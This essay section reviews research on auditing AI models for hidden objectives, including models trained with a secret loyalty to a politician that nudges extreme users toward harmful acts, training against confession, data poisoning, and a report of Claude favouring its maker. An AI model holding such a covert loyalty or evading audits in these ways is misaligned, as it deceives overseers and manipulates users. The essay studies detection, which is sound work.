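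The paper tests this by changing only the rule that picks the questions. It also includes cases where the sponsored product is the best one, so that the test doesn't count every sponsored choice as a harm. The results show that an auditor has to test the whole conversation, starting with the first question, before clearing a shopping assistant. Because the shoppers are simulated, the results can't show how much real customers lose.

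### Searching for a planted objective

All these tests start with a suspected beneficiary. An objective is much harder to find when nobody knows whom it serves or when it operates. To study this problem, researchers train models to have a hidden objective and see whether auditors can find it.

In a 2025 study by Marks and co-authors, some teams trained models to have hidden objectives, and other teams, with different kinds of access to the models, tried to discover them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning never succeeded in that study under realistic conditions. Tools that examine a model's internal activity could recover hidden objectives. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into simpler patterns that people can often label.

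Lamerton and Roger then studied loyalty to a particular person. They trained three sizes of a freely available model to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit one politician. The models behaved normally with everyone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the right conditions.

The auditors could only send prompts and read replies, which is known as black-box access. Lamerton and Roger tried five methods, including asking the model about its loyalties and writing the start of its answer for it. They tried each method 30 times on each model for every level of knowledge:

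| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any method |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The same, and what sets off this loyalty | 0% |
| The same, and who benefits, but not what sets off the loyalty | 17% |

The best single result, 17%, came from questioning the middle-sized model directly. Across all five methods and the three models, auditors who knew who benefited succeeded less than 5% of the time. With only 30 tries, a method that works one time in ten would have about a 4% chance of failing every time. But the first three rows cover 1,350 tries on these models with no successes, so bad luck is unlikely to explain much of the failure.

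An automated auditing tool called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did little better at these levels. When it was also told who the politician was and what triggered the loyalty, it drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations. Even then the result was hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before Lamerton and Roger had trained it. They got a clearer result by giving the middle-sized model fixed prompts and changing only the politician's name. The model showed loyalty 18% of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8% of the time for four others.

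Access to the training data was more useful. Lamerton and Roger gave another language model 100 random training examples and asked it to rate how worrying each was. When one example in eight was planted, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, and the model probably missed more planted examples than it caught, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilled attacker could write examples that look harmless.

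That study did not test tools that examine a model's internal activity, so it can't show how much better an auditor with full access would do. Even with the same kind of access, success rates vary. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. How easily an automated investigator found the behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and further training against confession made it harder to find. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts.

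### How closely planted loyalties resemble real ones

If success depends so much on how researchers plant an objective, these rates may not apply to a company's model. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied was rare and extreme. It stayed hidden until a user showed a particular set of views, and then it was obvious. A chatbot that favours its maker might do so slightly in thousands of ordinary answers, as Claude did when it picked research papers for someone considering a job at Anthropic. Nobody could spot that in one conversation, but a researcher who compares many answers about different companies can find it without knowing a trigger.

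The auditor of a commercial model also has a better first guess than Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who did not know which politician to suspect unless someone told them. When the worry is epistemic capture, the owner is the obvious suspect, followed by its advertisers and large investors. The auditor therefore starts in the fourth row of the table.

In other ways, the experiments are too easy. The researchers knew what they had planted, so they could tell when an audit had succeeded. An auditor who finds nothing in a company's model can't tell whether a loyalty is absent or well hidden. Lamerton and Roger's models also sometimes failed to show their loyalty outside the conditions the researchers had trained for, and a company with more money and better data could probably train a loyalty in more thoroughly.

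Real bias may also arise without anyone planting an objective. A model may favour its maker because it associates its own name with good things, or because users gave higher ratings to answers that happened to help the company. An auditor looking for a secret instruction or a suspicious set of training examples would find neither. Each example might look reasonable, and the bias could come from which ones the company kept.

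Outside auditors are least likely to catch a loyalty that the developer itself planted, because the developer decides whether anyone else may read the training examples it wrote. If a stranger had slipped bad examples into the training data, the developer would have every reason to search for them and could open all its files to an auditor.
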